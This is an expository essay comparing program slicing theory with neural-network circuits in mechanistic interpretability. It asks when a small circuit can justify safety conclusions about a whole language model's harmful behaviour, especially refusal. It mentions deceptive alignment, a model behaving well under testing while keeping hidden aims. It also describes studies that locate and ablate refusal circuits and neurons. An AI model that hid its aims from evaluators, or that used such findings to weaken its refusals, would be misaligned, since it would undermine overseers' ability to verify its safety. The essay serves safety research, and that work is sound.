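# When a neural circuit can stand in for the whole network in reasoning about a harmful behaviour

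## Program slices, neural circuits and the question of substitution

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Engineers design the training process, but they do not write the computation it produces, and nobody can understand that computation just by looking at the numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the computation is. One of its main techniques is to cut the network down to a small part, called a circuit, that still produces some behaviour of interest, and to study the circuit in place of the network.

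Since the early 1980s, software engineers have cut programs down in a similar way using program slicing, which removes statements that do not affect a chosen result. Program slicing has exact definitions of what the smaller program must share with the larger one, and theorems about when it does, whereas circuit analysis relies mostly on measurement. This difference matters when the behaviour is harmful, because anyone who finds a circuit harmless will want to conclude that the network is harmless too.

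Few publications connect the two fields. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does so by using a set of inputs and a set of output neurons as the chosen result. The comparison between slicing and the circuits that researchers find in language models rests mostly on argument, with almost no published results to support it.

### A program and its slice

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) starts from the observation that a programmer fixing a bug cares about one wrong value and ignores the code that has nothing to do with it. Weiser cited an estimate that maintenance took 67 percent of all programming effort, and most of the people doing it had not designed the program. The paper proposes finding the relevant code automatically. The journal version (Weiser, 1984) describes the result as an independent program "guaranteed to represent faithfully the original program" within a chosen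 part of its behaviour.

A standard example, from *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994), is a program that takes a number n and computes both the sum and the product of the first n positive integers. Its slice for the product is shown on the right.

```
      full program                    slice for product

 1    n = input                       n = input
 2    i = 1                           i = 1
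 3    sum = 0
 4    product = 1                     product = 1
 5    while i <= n:                   while i <= n:
 6        sum = sum + i
 7        product = product * i           product = product * i
 8        i = i + 1                       i = i + 1
 9    print sum
10    print product                   print product
```

For n = 4 the full program prints 10 and 24, and the slice prints 24. Lines 3, 6 and 9 can go because no value of `sum` ever finds its way into `product`. Line 8 has to stay even though it never mentions `product`: without it, `i` would remain at 1 and the loop would never end. Lines 1 and 5 stay because they settle how many times the multiplication runs. (Tip notes that Weiser's own algorithm would drop line 10 as well, since printing a value changes no variable.)

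Slicing a program starts with a slicing criterion, which specifies what the slice must preserve. The criterion consists of a point in the program and a set of variables, here line 10 and `product`. Weiser compared it to a window through which an observer sees only the value of `product` each time the run reaches line 10. The observer must be unable to tell the slice from the original. A program slice is therefore the original program with statements deleted that still computes the same values for the criterion whenever the original finishes. The whole program also meets this definition, so the interesting slices are the ones that are much smaller.

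The theorems behind slicing justify using a slice to reason about the full program. Someone who proves that `product` is never negative at line 10 of the slice has also proved it for the full program, but has learned nothing about `sum`.

### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Every component takes its input from the running vector and adds its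 output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier components. At the end, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

This additive design makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with the heads and feed-forward layers as nodes. Each component takes in the sum of everything before it, so every earlier component connects to it, including those many layers back. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for testing, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) put the number of connections in its graph at about 32,000. GPT-3, released a year after GPT-2, has 96 layers.

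### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a chosen subset of these components and connections. Researchers run it with everything else ablated, meaning that they replace the output of every component outside the circuit with a stand-in value. Many papers call this "patching".

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known neural circuits. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name. Conmy and colleagues later automated the search for such circuits. Their method starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output,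 removing each connection that can be cut while barely changing the result. On sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, the method kept 68 of the 32,000 connections.

Deleting a statement from a program leaves nothing to fill in, but a component outside the circuit still has a place in the sum that forms the running vector. Researchers have to decide what to put there, and three choices are common.

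Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, and removing it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. They also found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation instead. This replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which erases whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the task sentences but used three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but lost which names appeared in the task sentence and the fact that one was repeated.

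Resample ablation inserts the component's output from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues preferred it because more interpretability projects had used it. They also report Chan and colleagues' 2022 argument that zeros and averages push a model into internal states too far from any it could actually reach. All three methods, zero, mean and resample ablation, disturb the circuit itself. Geng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) that the remaining components still compute normally, but some of their inputs have changed.

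A list of components is therefore not enough to define a testable circuit. The same 26 heads compute different functions from text to predictions depending on whether the components outside the circuit are replaced with zeros or with averages, and one function might have a property that the other lacks. Researchers compare a circuit with the original network using a faithfulness score, which measures how closely their outputs match on a set of prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complain in *MIB* that the exact definition of this score is often ad hoc.

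### Safety properties and average scores

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this definition formal. One of the paper's examples is that two processes are never in a section of code at the same time if only one may occupy it. Under the definition, any run that violates the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Generated text fits this definition quite well, because once a model has printed instructions for synthesising a dangerous chemical, a warning in the next paragraph does not retract them.

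For a language model, a safety property is a statement that a specified harmful output never occurs over a stated range of inputs. Models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they have computed, so "never" may be out of reach. The statement then becomes that the harmful output occurs below a stated rate. (The rate is an addition to Alpern and Schneider's definition, which judges each run separately.)

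An average task score can be high despite a few failures, whereas a safety property allows no failures, or allows them only up to the stated rate. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 of their sentences and found that it preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. This is excellent evidence that the model can do the task, but it also means that the model preferred the wrong name roughly 700 times in every 100,000 sentences. If the wrong name were a harmful output, each of those would be a violation.

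The distinction matters in practice because deployed models answer so many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can measure, for a given query, harmful-output probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If a model had that rate on every query, a billion queries would yield about 100,000 harmful outputs, yet a test of a thousand queries would find none about nine times out of ten. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports eliciting one such rare failure, severe overconsumption of computing resources, from ten open-weight and two frontier models. Average-case evaluation does not show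 this behaviour.

Faithfulness scores are usually averages as well. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, scores circuits on completing sentences with the right name, on arithmetic and on multiple-choice questions. A circuit that matched its network on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts would do extremely well on such an average, but the remaining prompt might be the only one that matters for safety.

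### From circuit to network

When someone studies a circuit in order to learn about a harmful behaviour, they rely, openly or not, on the following inference:

> The circuit has property P. Therefore the full network has property P.

A circuit is an attractive substitute for the whole network because it is small enough for a person to examine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of mechanistic interpretability for safety. It argues that the standard measures, which train and test a model on its visible behaviour, are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but retains aims its developers would reject. Looking inside the model would help, but a whole language model is too large to read. Conmy and colleagues note that researchers have reverse-engineered a few small models on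 all their training data, but that this is intractable for language models, so the field studies one task at a time. A person can go through a circuit of 26 attention heads and say what each one does.

It may also be possible to prove that small circuits are safe over a whole set of inputs. A neural network verifier is a program that determines whether any input in a specified set leads a network to an output specified as unsafe. If none does, the result holds for every input in the set, even when there are infinitely many, which testing cannot establish. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applied such tools to circuits, but in vision models of the modest size common in verification research. Deployed language models are far larger. If a circuit could stand in for its network, a proof about the circuit would also apply to a network too large to verify directly.

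Two recent studies of refusal, the behaviour in which a model declines a harmful request, give reason for caution. *SafeEvo* (2026) examined base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to act as assistants. From each model the researchers extracted a circuit with less than 1 percent of the parameters. On harmful queries unlike those used to find the circuits, every circuit refused 100 percent of the time, while the full models refused between 15 and 48 percent of the time. Consistent refusal was therefore a property of the circuits but not of the full networks. The circuits do seem to produce the models' refusals, since ablating them reduced refusals to almost nothing. In the intact model, though, the other 99 percent of the parameters also affect the output, and the model complies with most harmful queries.

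A circuit can also refuse less often than the full network. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that does have assistant training. One of their circuits, with 21,605 connections, had a faithfulness score of 86.5 percent, just above their 85 percent threshold for calling a circuit faithful. When they had it generate answers to 16 harmful prompts, it refused 12, while the full model refused all 16. The sample is small, and an error in this direction would make the network look worse than it is, but a circuit that passed the threshold still failed to match the network's behaviour on a quarter of the prompts.

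Neither result rules out substitution in general. But the inference, as it stands, does not specify what the circuit preserves, over which inputs, or within what tolerance, and nobody can judge it without these terms. A slicing criterion and the definition of a slice would require stating them.

The behaviour a circuit preserves depends on the quantity researchers measured when they found it. For the sentence about the war that began in 1517, they measured the total probability of the years after 17 minus that of the rest. A circuit could match the network exactly on this difference while moving most of the probability from "18" to "76". That circuit could be used to reason about whether the network predicts a later year, but not about which year it predicts, much as the slice for `product` can't be used to answer questions about `sum`.

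Slicing, in its original form, covers every input on which the program finishes, so the range of inputs is easy to overlook. Tip calls such slices static and contrasts them with dynamic slices, which hold only for a particular test case. Circuits start out much closer to dynamic slices. Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates, so any wider claim about how GPT-2 small handles names needs further evidence. A safety property usually has to hold over a far larger range of inputs, including prompts written by people trying to make the model misbehave.

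Slicing requires identical values, but a circuit almost never reproduces its network exactly, so anyone substituting one for the other must decide how large a difference to accept. Hadad and colleagues define a robust circuit as one whose outputs differ from the network's by at most a fixed amount for every input in a stated region, with the ablated components replaced by stated values. How small that amount must be depends on the property. Suppose the safety property requires that a harmful output have a probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 on any prompt in the range, and that the circuit's probability is known only to be within 1 in 100 of the network's. Even if the circuit's probability of harm is zero on every prompt, the network's could be a hundred times the limit.

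## What a sound slice guarantees

The guarantee for a program slice fixes terms that are usually left open for circuits. A slice preserves the values in its criterion exactly, on every input for which the original program finishes. Weiser formally defined this guarantee, and later theorists worked out how far it extends, mostly by studying programs that crash or never finish. They wanted soundness, which means that a conclusion drawn from the slice also holds for the original program. Concluding that a program is safe requires a different guarantee from concluding that it is dangerous.

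### Weiser's definition

The definition begins with a complete record of a run, which Weiser called a state trajectory. It lists, in order, a pair (n, s) for each statement the run executes, where n is the statement and s gives the value of every variable just before it executes. On input 4, the ten-line program that computes a sum and a product has a trajectory of 23 pairs: four for the set-up lines, 16 for four passes through the four-line loop, one for the final test of the loop condition and two for the print statements.

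A slicing criterion C = (i, V) selects part of this record. The projection of the trajectory onto C, written Proj_C, keeps only the pairs whose statement is i, and only the variables in V from those pairs. With the criterion (10, {product}), one of the 23 pairs remains, in which `product` is 24. With (8, {product}), four remain, because the run reaches line 8 once in each pass, and the values of `product` are 1, 2, 6 and 24.

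A slice S of a program P on the criterion C is any executable program with two properties:

1. Deleting zero or more statements from P gives S.
2. Whenever P halts on an input with trajectory T, S also halts on that input, with a trajectory T′ such that Proj_C(T) = Proj_C′(T′).

C′ is the same as C unless the slice lacks statement i, in which case the comparison uses the nearest later statement in the slice. On input 4, the product slice's trajectory has only 17 pairs, but its projection is the same single pair, with `product` equal to 24.

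The second property must hold for every input on which P halts, so a single mismatch disqualifies a candidate. It places no condition on inputs for which P runs forever.

### Why slices keep too much

The definition does not explain how to find a slice. Ideally one would want the smallest, but Weiser showed that no algorithm can find it for every program. The argument uses a fragment like this one:

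```
 1    read x
 2    if x:
          (some computation that does not involve x)
 3        x = 1
 4    else: x = 2
 5    print x
```

Suppose the criterion is the value of `x` at line 5. If the unnamed computation finishes, the slice must include line 3, because it sets the value that line 5 prints. If the computation never finishes, the program halts only on inputs that take the other branch. The definition covers only inputs on which the program halts, so the slice can omit line 3. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice would therefore show whether any given computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

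Weiser therefore looked for slices that are certainly correct but possibly too large. The algorithm works backwards from the criterion, tracking which variables could affect the result. It adds every statement that assigns a value to one of them, then every branch that decides whether one of those statements runs. The branch conditions contain variables of their own, so the process repeats until there is nothing new to add. It always ends because the slice can only grow and can't exceed the whole program.

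Weiser described the resulting slices as "guaranteed to have the slice properties but with possibly too many statements". For example, if a program contains `y = x - x`, an algorithm of this kind keeps the statements that set `x`, even though `y` is always zero. Unnecessary statements make the slice longer but don't make conclusions about the program false, as a missing statement can. A drawback of this caution is that some programs, as Weiser acknowledged, have no slice significantly smaller than themselves.

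Weiser's algorithm keeps a statement unless the structure of the program shows that it is irrelevant. Circuit discovery usually does the opposite. The automated search by Conmy and colleagues drops any connection that the test prompts don't show to be relevant, so it tends to lose connections that matter only on other prompts. This is much of the reason the search can discard nearly all of a network's connections, and it is also why the result comes with no guarantee beyond the test prompts.

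### The same values at every step

Weiser's definition requires a slice to preserve only the values at the criterion. Reps and Yang, in *The Semantics of Program Slicing*, proved that slices built by tracing dependences preserve considerably more. They studied a small programming language with assignments, conditionals and while loops. To build a slice, they start from a chosen statement and trace back to every statement that supplies a value it uses (data dependence) or decides whether it runs (control dependence), then repeat this for each statement they find.

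Their Slicing Theorem concerns a program P, a slice Q and an initial state σ, meaning the values that the variables have before the run starts. If P halts on σ, then for any initial state σ′ that agrees with σ on the variables whose starting values Q uses:

1. The slice also halts when it starts from σ′.
2. Each statement in the slice produces the same series of values as it does in P.
3. Both programs finish with the same values for the variables whose final values Q preserves.

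The second clause requires much more than matching the final output. Each assignment in the slice must assign the same sequence of values as it does in the original program, and each test must produce the same sequence of true and false results. On input 4, line 7 assigns 1, 2, 6 and 24 to `product` in both the full program and the slice, line 8 assigns 2, 3, 4 and 5 to `i`, and the loop test is true four times and then false. A program that multiplied the numbers from 4 down to 1 would also print 24, but its multiplication line would produce 4, 12, 24 and 24.

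When the second clause holds, the slice can be used to learn how the original program reaches its result. For example, if `i` never exceeds 5 in the slice on this input, it never exceeds 5 in the full program either.

A faithfulness score usually compares outputs, so even a perfect score would correspond only to the third clause. A circuit could give the right next token while its attention heads produced values quite different from those they produce in the full network. A researcher who studies a head in a circuit and concludes that it does the same job in the full network is relying on something like the second clause, which an output score does not test.

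Under Reps and Yang's Termination Theorem, if two or more slices together make up the whole program and all of them halt on some initial state, the program halts on that state too. The slices for the sum and the product together cover all ten lines, so if both halt, so does the full program. Knowing only that the product slice halts would not be enough, because one of the missing lines might contain an endless loop. Researchers who study circuits one task at a time rarely have a set of circuits that covers the whole network.

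### A loop that never ends

The Slicing Theorem begins with the condition "if P halts". This program, adapted from one by Reps and Yang, shows what can happen when P doesn't:

```
      full program                    slice for x

 1    x = 1
 2    while true:
 3        x = x + 1
 4    x = 0                           x = 0
 5    print x                         print x
```

Line 4 overwrites whatever the loop did to `x`, so the first three lines have no effect on the value at line 5, and the slice leaves them out. The slice prints 0, but the full program prints nothing because it never leaves the loop. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only initial states on which the full program halts, and this program halts on none.

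Suppose that line 4 deleted a user's files. A reader of the slice would correctly conclude that the slice deletes them, but the full program would never delete them. Weiser noted that there is no way to guarantee that a slice runs forever whenever the original program does.

The more worrying gap for safety concerns programs that never halt. Barraclough, Binkley and colleagues (2009), in *A Trajectory-based Strict Semantics for Program Slicing*, point out that Weiser's condition holds automatically for these programs, since there are no halting runs to compare. For example, one could delete every statement that does anything from a web server that runs until somebody switches it off, and what is left would still count as a slice. This empty program would be harmless, but that would tell us nothing about the server.

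In practice, slicing algorithms behave better than this. Barraclough and colleagues give the example of a controller that repeatedly reads a temperature and a pressure, sounds an alarm if the pressure is too high, and calls a checkpoint routine if the temperature is too high. When Weiser's algorithm slices this program for the temperature at the checkpoint, it removes the pressure reading and the alarm. The slice reaches the checkpoint as often as the original, with the same temperatures. But neither program halts, so Weiser's definition does not account for this agreement.

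Some theorists tried to account for this by changing what the original program means. In a scheme Cartwright and Felleisen introduced, a program continues past an infinite loop, and the variables the loop was changing become undefined. If `y = 1` comes after an infinite loop that changes only `x`, `y` ends up as 1. The slice now agrees with the program, but only because the theory gives the program a run that no computer could carry out. This is a poor basis for safety claims because it would count harm that comes after an infinite loop as harm the program does. Barraclough and colleagues instead defined a program's meaning using finite stretches of real runs, and proved that the standard slicing algorithms preserve that meaning whether or not the program halts.

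### Programs that run forever

Much modern software is meant to run indefinitely. Ranganath, Amtoft and colleagues wanted a standard of correctness for slices of such programs, partly because engineers had begun to use slicing to reason about security. In *A New Foundation for Control Dependence and Slicing for Modern Program Structures*, they adapted weak bisimulation from the theory of concurrent systems. It compares two programs step by step, so neither has to finish.

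The state of a program consists of its current position and the current values of its variables. A step is observable if it executes a statement that the slice retains, and silent otherwise. A relation between the states of the original and the states of the slice is a weak bisimulation if two conditions hold for every related pair of states:

- If either program takes a silent step, the other can take zero or more silent steps, after which their states are again related.
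- If either program takes an observable step at statement n, the other can get to n through silent steps alone and execute it too, after which their states are again related.

Ranganath and colleagues relate a state of the original program to a state of the slice when both programs will next reach the same retained statement and agree on every variable whose current value a retained statement might still read. They prove that this relation is a weak bisimulation if the slice keeps enough of the program. Because both programs start in the same state, they reach the same retained statements in the same order, with the same relevant values at each one, however long they run.

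In their proof, Ranganath and colleagues replace each removed assignment with an instruction that does nothing, and each removed test with an instruction that picks a branch arbitrarily. The theorem holds whichever branch it picks, so a correct slice doesn't depend on how the removed tests come out. Circuits generally lack this property, since what they compute can depend on the method of ablation. By the standard of slicing, if the result depends on what replaces the removed components, those components were relevant.

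This guarantee holds only if the slice keeps every loop that might prevent the program from reaching a retained statement. In the endless loop example, the slice would have to keep the line `while true`, and it would get stuck there just as the full program does. The slice could still omit the line inside the loop.

If the slice leaves such loops out, a weaker relation holds. Ranganath, Amtoft and colleagues (2004) showed this in an earlier technical report with almost the same title, and called the relation a quasi-bisimulation. The slice can still match every observable step of the original, but the original can match the slice's steps only while it can reach another retained statement. The slice may therefore carry on after the original has got stuck.

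These proofs treat a program as a single block of code. Masud and Lisper, in *Semantic Correctness of Dependence-Based Slicing for Interprocedural, Possibly Nonterminating Programs*, have since given a general proof for programs with several procedures.

### Relaxed slicing

Crashes cause the same problem as endless loops, since both stop a program from reaching its later statements. In *Cut branches before looking for bugs*, Léchenet, Kosmatov and Le Gall (2018) asked what engineers can conclude about a program that might crash or run forever if they check only a slice of it.

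Léchenet and colleagues kept the slices small and proved a weaker theorem, using proof-checking software to confirm each step. Keeping every earlier statement that might crash or loop would have made the slices much larger. The project's website, *Relaxed Slicing*, describes the result in terms of projections. A projection here is the part of a program's trajectory that occurs at the statements the slice retains. The original program's projection is a prefix of the slice's, so the slice does everything that the original does at those statements, in the same order and with the same values, and may then do more. If the original finishes without an error, the two projections are equal.

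A short program with two divisions shows the possibilities:

```
      full program                    slice for b

 1    n = input                       n = input
 2    a = 10 / n
 3    b = 10 / (n * (n - 3))          b = 10 / (n * (n - 3))
 4    print a
 5    print b                         print b
```

On input 5, both programs finish and compute 1 for `b`. On input 3, both divide by zero at line 3 and crash. On input 0, the slice crashes at line 3, but the full program crashes at line 2 and so never reaches that error.

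The prefix property has two consequences for verification. The first is that if the slice has no errors, the original has none in the statements that the slice retains. Suppose the original did fail at a retained statement on some input. That failure would be the last item in its projection. The slice's projection starts with the same items, so the slice would fail at the same place. An error-free slice does not rule out failures in the statements it omits. For example, an error-free slice for `b` would leave line 2 unchecked. Engineers can address this by checking several slices that together retain every statement that might fail.

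If a slice does have an error on some input, the original either has the same error or never reaches it, because it first runs into a different error or an endless loop in code that the slice left out. So if the original is meant to finish without errors, an error in the slice is evidence that something is wrong with the original on that input, though not necessarily the same error.

### Proving safety and finding danger

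Engineers can treat harmful behaviour as an error by adding a check that stops the program just before it would cause harm. If a relaxed slice is then proved never to cause that harm at the retained statements, the proof also holds for those statements in the full program, but a harm found in the slice may never occur in the full program.

Let B(P) be the set of everything the full program can do at the points of interest over the stated inputs, and let B(S) be the same set for the smaller program. We need B(P) ⊆ B(S), meaning that the smaller program can do everything the full one can, to prove that a harm is absent from the full program by showing that it is absent from the smaller one. We need B(S) ⊆ B(P), meaning that the smaller program has no new behaviours, to conclude that the full program is harmful because the smaller one is. A weak bisimulation guarantees both inclusions. Relaxed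 slicing guarantees the first, apart from the extra steps that the slice may take.

The slicing theorems are about ordinary programs, so this distinction applies to neural networks only by analogy, but the two refusal studies illustrate it well. The circuits in *SafeEvo* refused more often than the full models, so using them to prove that the models never comply would have led to a false conclusion. The circuit that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu extracted refused less often than its full model, so the mistake there would be to conclude that the full model complies because the circuit does. Circuits can evidently lead to both kinds of mistake, while a slice can lead only to the second, because the theorems exclude the first.

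The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easy they are to correct. If a circuit gives a harmful answer to a prompt, a researcher can check it by running the full network on the same prompt. This makes circuits useful for finding suspicious prompts even without a guarantee. If a circuit gives no harmful answers, there is no particular prompt to check, and confirming the result would mean testing the full network over the whole range of inputs, which is the work the circuit was meant to save.

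A circuit used to prove safety may overestimate the network's probability of harm by any amount, but it must not underestimate it by more than a known amount. Suppose the safety property allows a harmful output with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and someone has proved that the circuit's probability never exceeds 1 in 20,000. It would then be enough to show that the network's probability is never more than 1 in 20,000 above the circuit's. Most faithfulness scores do not separate overestimates from underestimates.

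### From one token to a whole answer

A transformer computes the probabilities for the next token in a forward pass, which takes the text through a fixed number of layers. A forward pass always halts, so endless loops are not a problem within a single prediction. If a circuit gave exactly the same probabilities as the full network for every text in some range, then within that range a conclusion about the next token drawn from either one would hold for the other.

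Generating an answer is different, because it is a loop:

```
 1    text = prompt
 2    while text is unfinished:
 3        probabilities = network(text)
 4        token = choose(probabilities)
 5        text = text + token
```

Replacing the network with a circuit changes line 3. If the circuit's predictions match the network's exactly on every text that can arise, and both runs use the same random choices in line 4, they produce the same text. But if the circuit chooses one different token, line 5 adds that token to the text, and every later prediction starts from a different input, so the rest of the two texts may differ greatly.

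This makes text generation a harder case than Barraclough and colleagues' temperature controller. The controller gets each new reading from a sensor, and in their example nothing it does with the pressure affects the temperature, so the slice can drop the pressure alarm without changing its own future inputs. A language model takes its own earlier output as input at every step. Whether its fortieth token is harmful may depend on all of the previous 39, so a slice for that token would have to include whatever determined the others. A circuit that researchers found by measuring one next-token prediction is not a slice of this larger computation.

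Small differences between a circuit and its network add up quickly. Suppose that, given the same text so far, the two produce the same next token 99 percent of the time. The chance that they match on all 200 tokens of an answer is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. With a 99.9 percent match per token, it is about 82 percent. Some differences don't matter, since two answers can use different words and be equally harmless. But once the texts differ, a guarantee about the circuit's accuracy on the original prompts no longer covers the tokens that follow.

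A limit on the circuit's error at each token also limits its error in the probability of a harmful answer. Assume the circuit and the network differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any set of next tokens, on every prompt and every partial answer the network might write. Their random choices can then be paired so that, while their texts are the same, they choose different tokens with probability at most ε at each step. Over T tokens, the probability that the texts ever differ is at most Tε. Identical answers are either both harmful or both harmless, so the probability of a harmful answer also differs by at most Tε. To guarantee a difference below 1 in 10,000 over 200 tokens, ε would have to be below about 1 in 2 million. This is a worst-case bound, and the real difference may be far smaller.

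The loop in line 2 usually ends when the model chooses a special token that marks the end of the text, so a circuit that chooses this token too early may stop before the harmful part would have begun. For example, the circuit might write a refusal and stop, while the full network writes the same refusal and then answers the question. Developers generally limit the length of an answer, which guarantees that the loop ends but does not make the circuit and the network stop at the same place. A slice may continue after the original program has stopped without invalidating proofs of safety, but a circuit that stops before its network leaves the rest of the network's answer unexamined.

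## Stating a harmful behaviour precisely enough to preserve it

A programmer can state a slicing criterion by naming a variable and a line of code. A language model has no named variable for harm, so anyone who wants a circuit to preserve a harmful behaviour must first choose a measurement to represent it. Most published work concerns refusal of harmful requests. Researchers measure refusal at several points in a run, and a circuit that preserves one measurement may not preserve the others.

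Some researchers define the behaviour by a score from the first forward pass, which produces the first token of the reply. Others use an internal quantity from partway through that pass. The third option is the label that a judge (a classifier or a second language model) assigns to the finished reply.

### The first token

Models tend to open their refusals in the same few ways. The documentation for the software toolkit *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives the token "I" an average probability of 0.95 at the start of its replies to harmful requests. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes refusal as a decision models typically commit to at the first token.

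*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) measures refusal as the average logit of a few refusal tokens, such as "I" and "Sorry", minus the average logit of a few affirmation tokens, such as "Sure" and "Here". A positive difference predicts refusal. On harmful prompts, this prediction matched what the model then wrote in 94 to 100 percent of cases across three model families. Computing the difference takes one forward pass, whereas judging a reply requires generating all of it.

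However, the gap preserves very little when used as a slicing criterion. A circuit can match it exactly while discarding everything that affects only the second and later tokens, and any component that raises the refusal and affirmation logits equally.

Liu and colleagues used the gap to find 50 neurons, out of 350,208 in the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B, that appeared to control refusal. Ablating them cut the gap by 64 percent on the prompts used to find them, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. The team then had the ablated model answer 520 harmful prompts. Replies changed form on 80 percent of the prompts, usually from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three replies counted as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. They concluded that the neurons control how the model words a refusal,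 and that other parts of the network determine whether it refuses.

In another test, the same paper counts 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance after 50 neurons are ablated. That is hard to reconcile with three in 520 unless "compliance" has a looser meaning in the smaller test.

The choice of tokens also affects which neurons are found. When the researchers switched to an entirely different refusal token, only 30 percent of the neurons were the same. A programmer would expect this, since slicing a program for a different variable gives a different slice.

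### A direction inside the network

A second kind of criterion uses the running vector that passes through the layers. Researchers average this vector over many harmful prompts and subtract its average over harmless ones. The running vector's component in the direction of this difference is a single number that tends to be higher when the model is going to refuse.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu took the direction at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, erased its component throughout the model, and then looked for connections that would restore it. A circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections recovered 98.84 percent of the component.

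A circuit for this criterion can be so small partly because it can discard everything after layer 15, which doesn't affect the number. Without those layers, the circuit can't produce a reply, so anyone drawing conclusions about refusal from it needs separate evidence that the later layers turn the number into a refusal.

Some evidence supports this for refusal. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated a set of 3,000 connections, the model's average log-odds of starting with a refusal token fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the layer-15 number recovered 94 percent of the loss. Their comparable test on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, gave a much weaker result. Replacing the number for sycophancy removed 30 percent of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers, while replacing the whole vector at the same layer removed 81 percent. How well a direction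 works as a criterion may therefore depend on the behaviour.

### The whole reply

The judge's label is closest to what people care about, but it makes the judge part of the behaviour's definition. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting refusal from tampering, asks a language model three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refuses, is coherent, and directly attempts the request. A separate classifier scores harm. The paper also describes an older method that looks for any of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot", in the first 150 characters. That method is closer to a first-token score, since a reply that opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions would count as a refusal.

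Preserving whether a model refuses is also different from preserving how harmful its answers are. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses separate measures for refusing a request, producing harmful content, recognising that a request is harmful and explaining why. A model that lacks the information needed to make a weapon may attempt an answer and still produce nothing dangerous. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that language-model judges overestimate the harm in replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them. Such a judge might therefore give the same label to a circuit that can write only that opening sentence and a network that can write the guide.

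A circuit that preserves the label can change the wording, because two replies with no words in common can both be refusals. But it has to keep every part of the network that might affect the label at any point in the reply, so it probably needs much more of the network than a circuit for the first token.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's results show how far these criteria can diverge. They built two circuits of 10,699 connections each by different methods and scored them on the log-odds of refusal at the first token. One recovered 85.6 percent of the difference in this score between the intact model and a version with the refusal direction erased, and the other recovered 71.1 percent. When the circuits wrote full replies to 64 harmful prompts, the first refused 90.6 percent of the time and the second 51.6 percent, compared with 98.4 percent for the full model. The first-token score ranked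 the circuits correctly, but the gap between them was about 15 points on that score and 39 points in refusals, so the score was not enough to work out the refusal rates.

### A margin for error

Once the criterion is a number, it is possible to say how closely the circuit must match it. Let h_N(x) be the full network's harm score on input x and h_C(x) the circuit's, with higher scores meaning more harm. The score could be the first-token gap with its sign reversed, so that it rises as compliance becomes more likely. Let τ be the level that the network must stay below, and δ the tolerance. Suppose that, for every input x in the stated range:

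1. |h_N(x) − h_C(x)| ≤ δ
2. h_C(x) < τ − δ

Then the network's score stays below τ on every input in the range, because

> h_N(x) ≤ h_C(x) + δ < (τ − δ) + δ = τ.

For example, if the limit τ is 1.0 and the tolerance δ is 0.3, the circuit's score must stay below 0.7. If its highest score on any input in the range is 0.5, the network's score can't exceed 0.8, which is 0.2 below the limit.

If the circuit's highest score were 0.8, the rule would not show whether the network stays under the limit, because the network's score on that input could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1. If the circuit scored above 1.3 on some input, the network would certainly be over the limit there. With this tolerance, circuit scores between 0.7 and 1.3 are therefore inconclusive. A looser tolerance widens that range. With a tolerance of 1.0, the circuit would have to score below zero on every input to show that the network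 stays under the limit.

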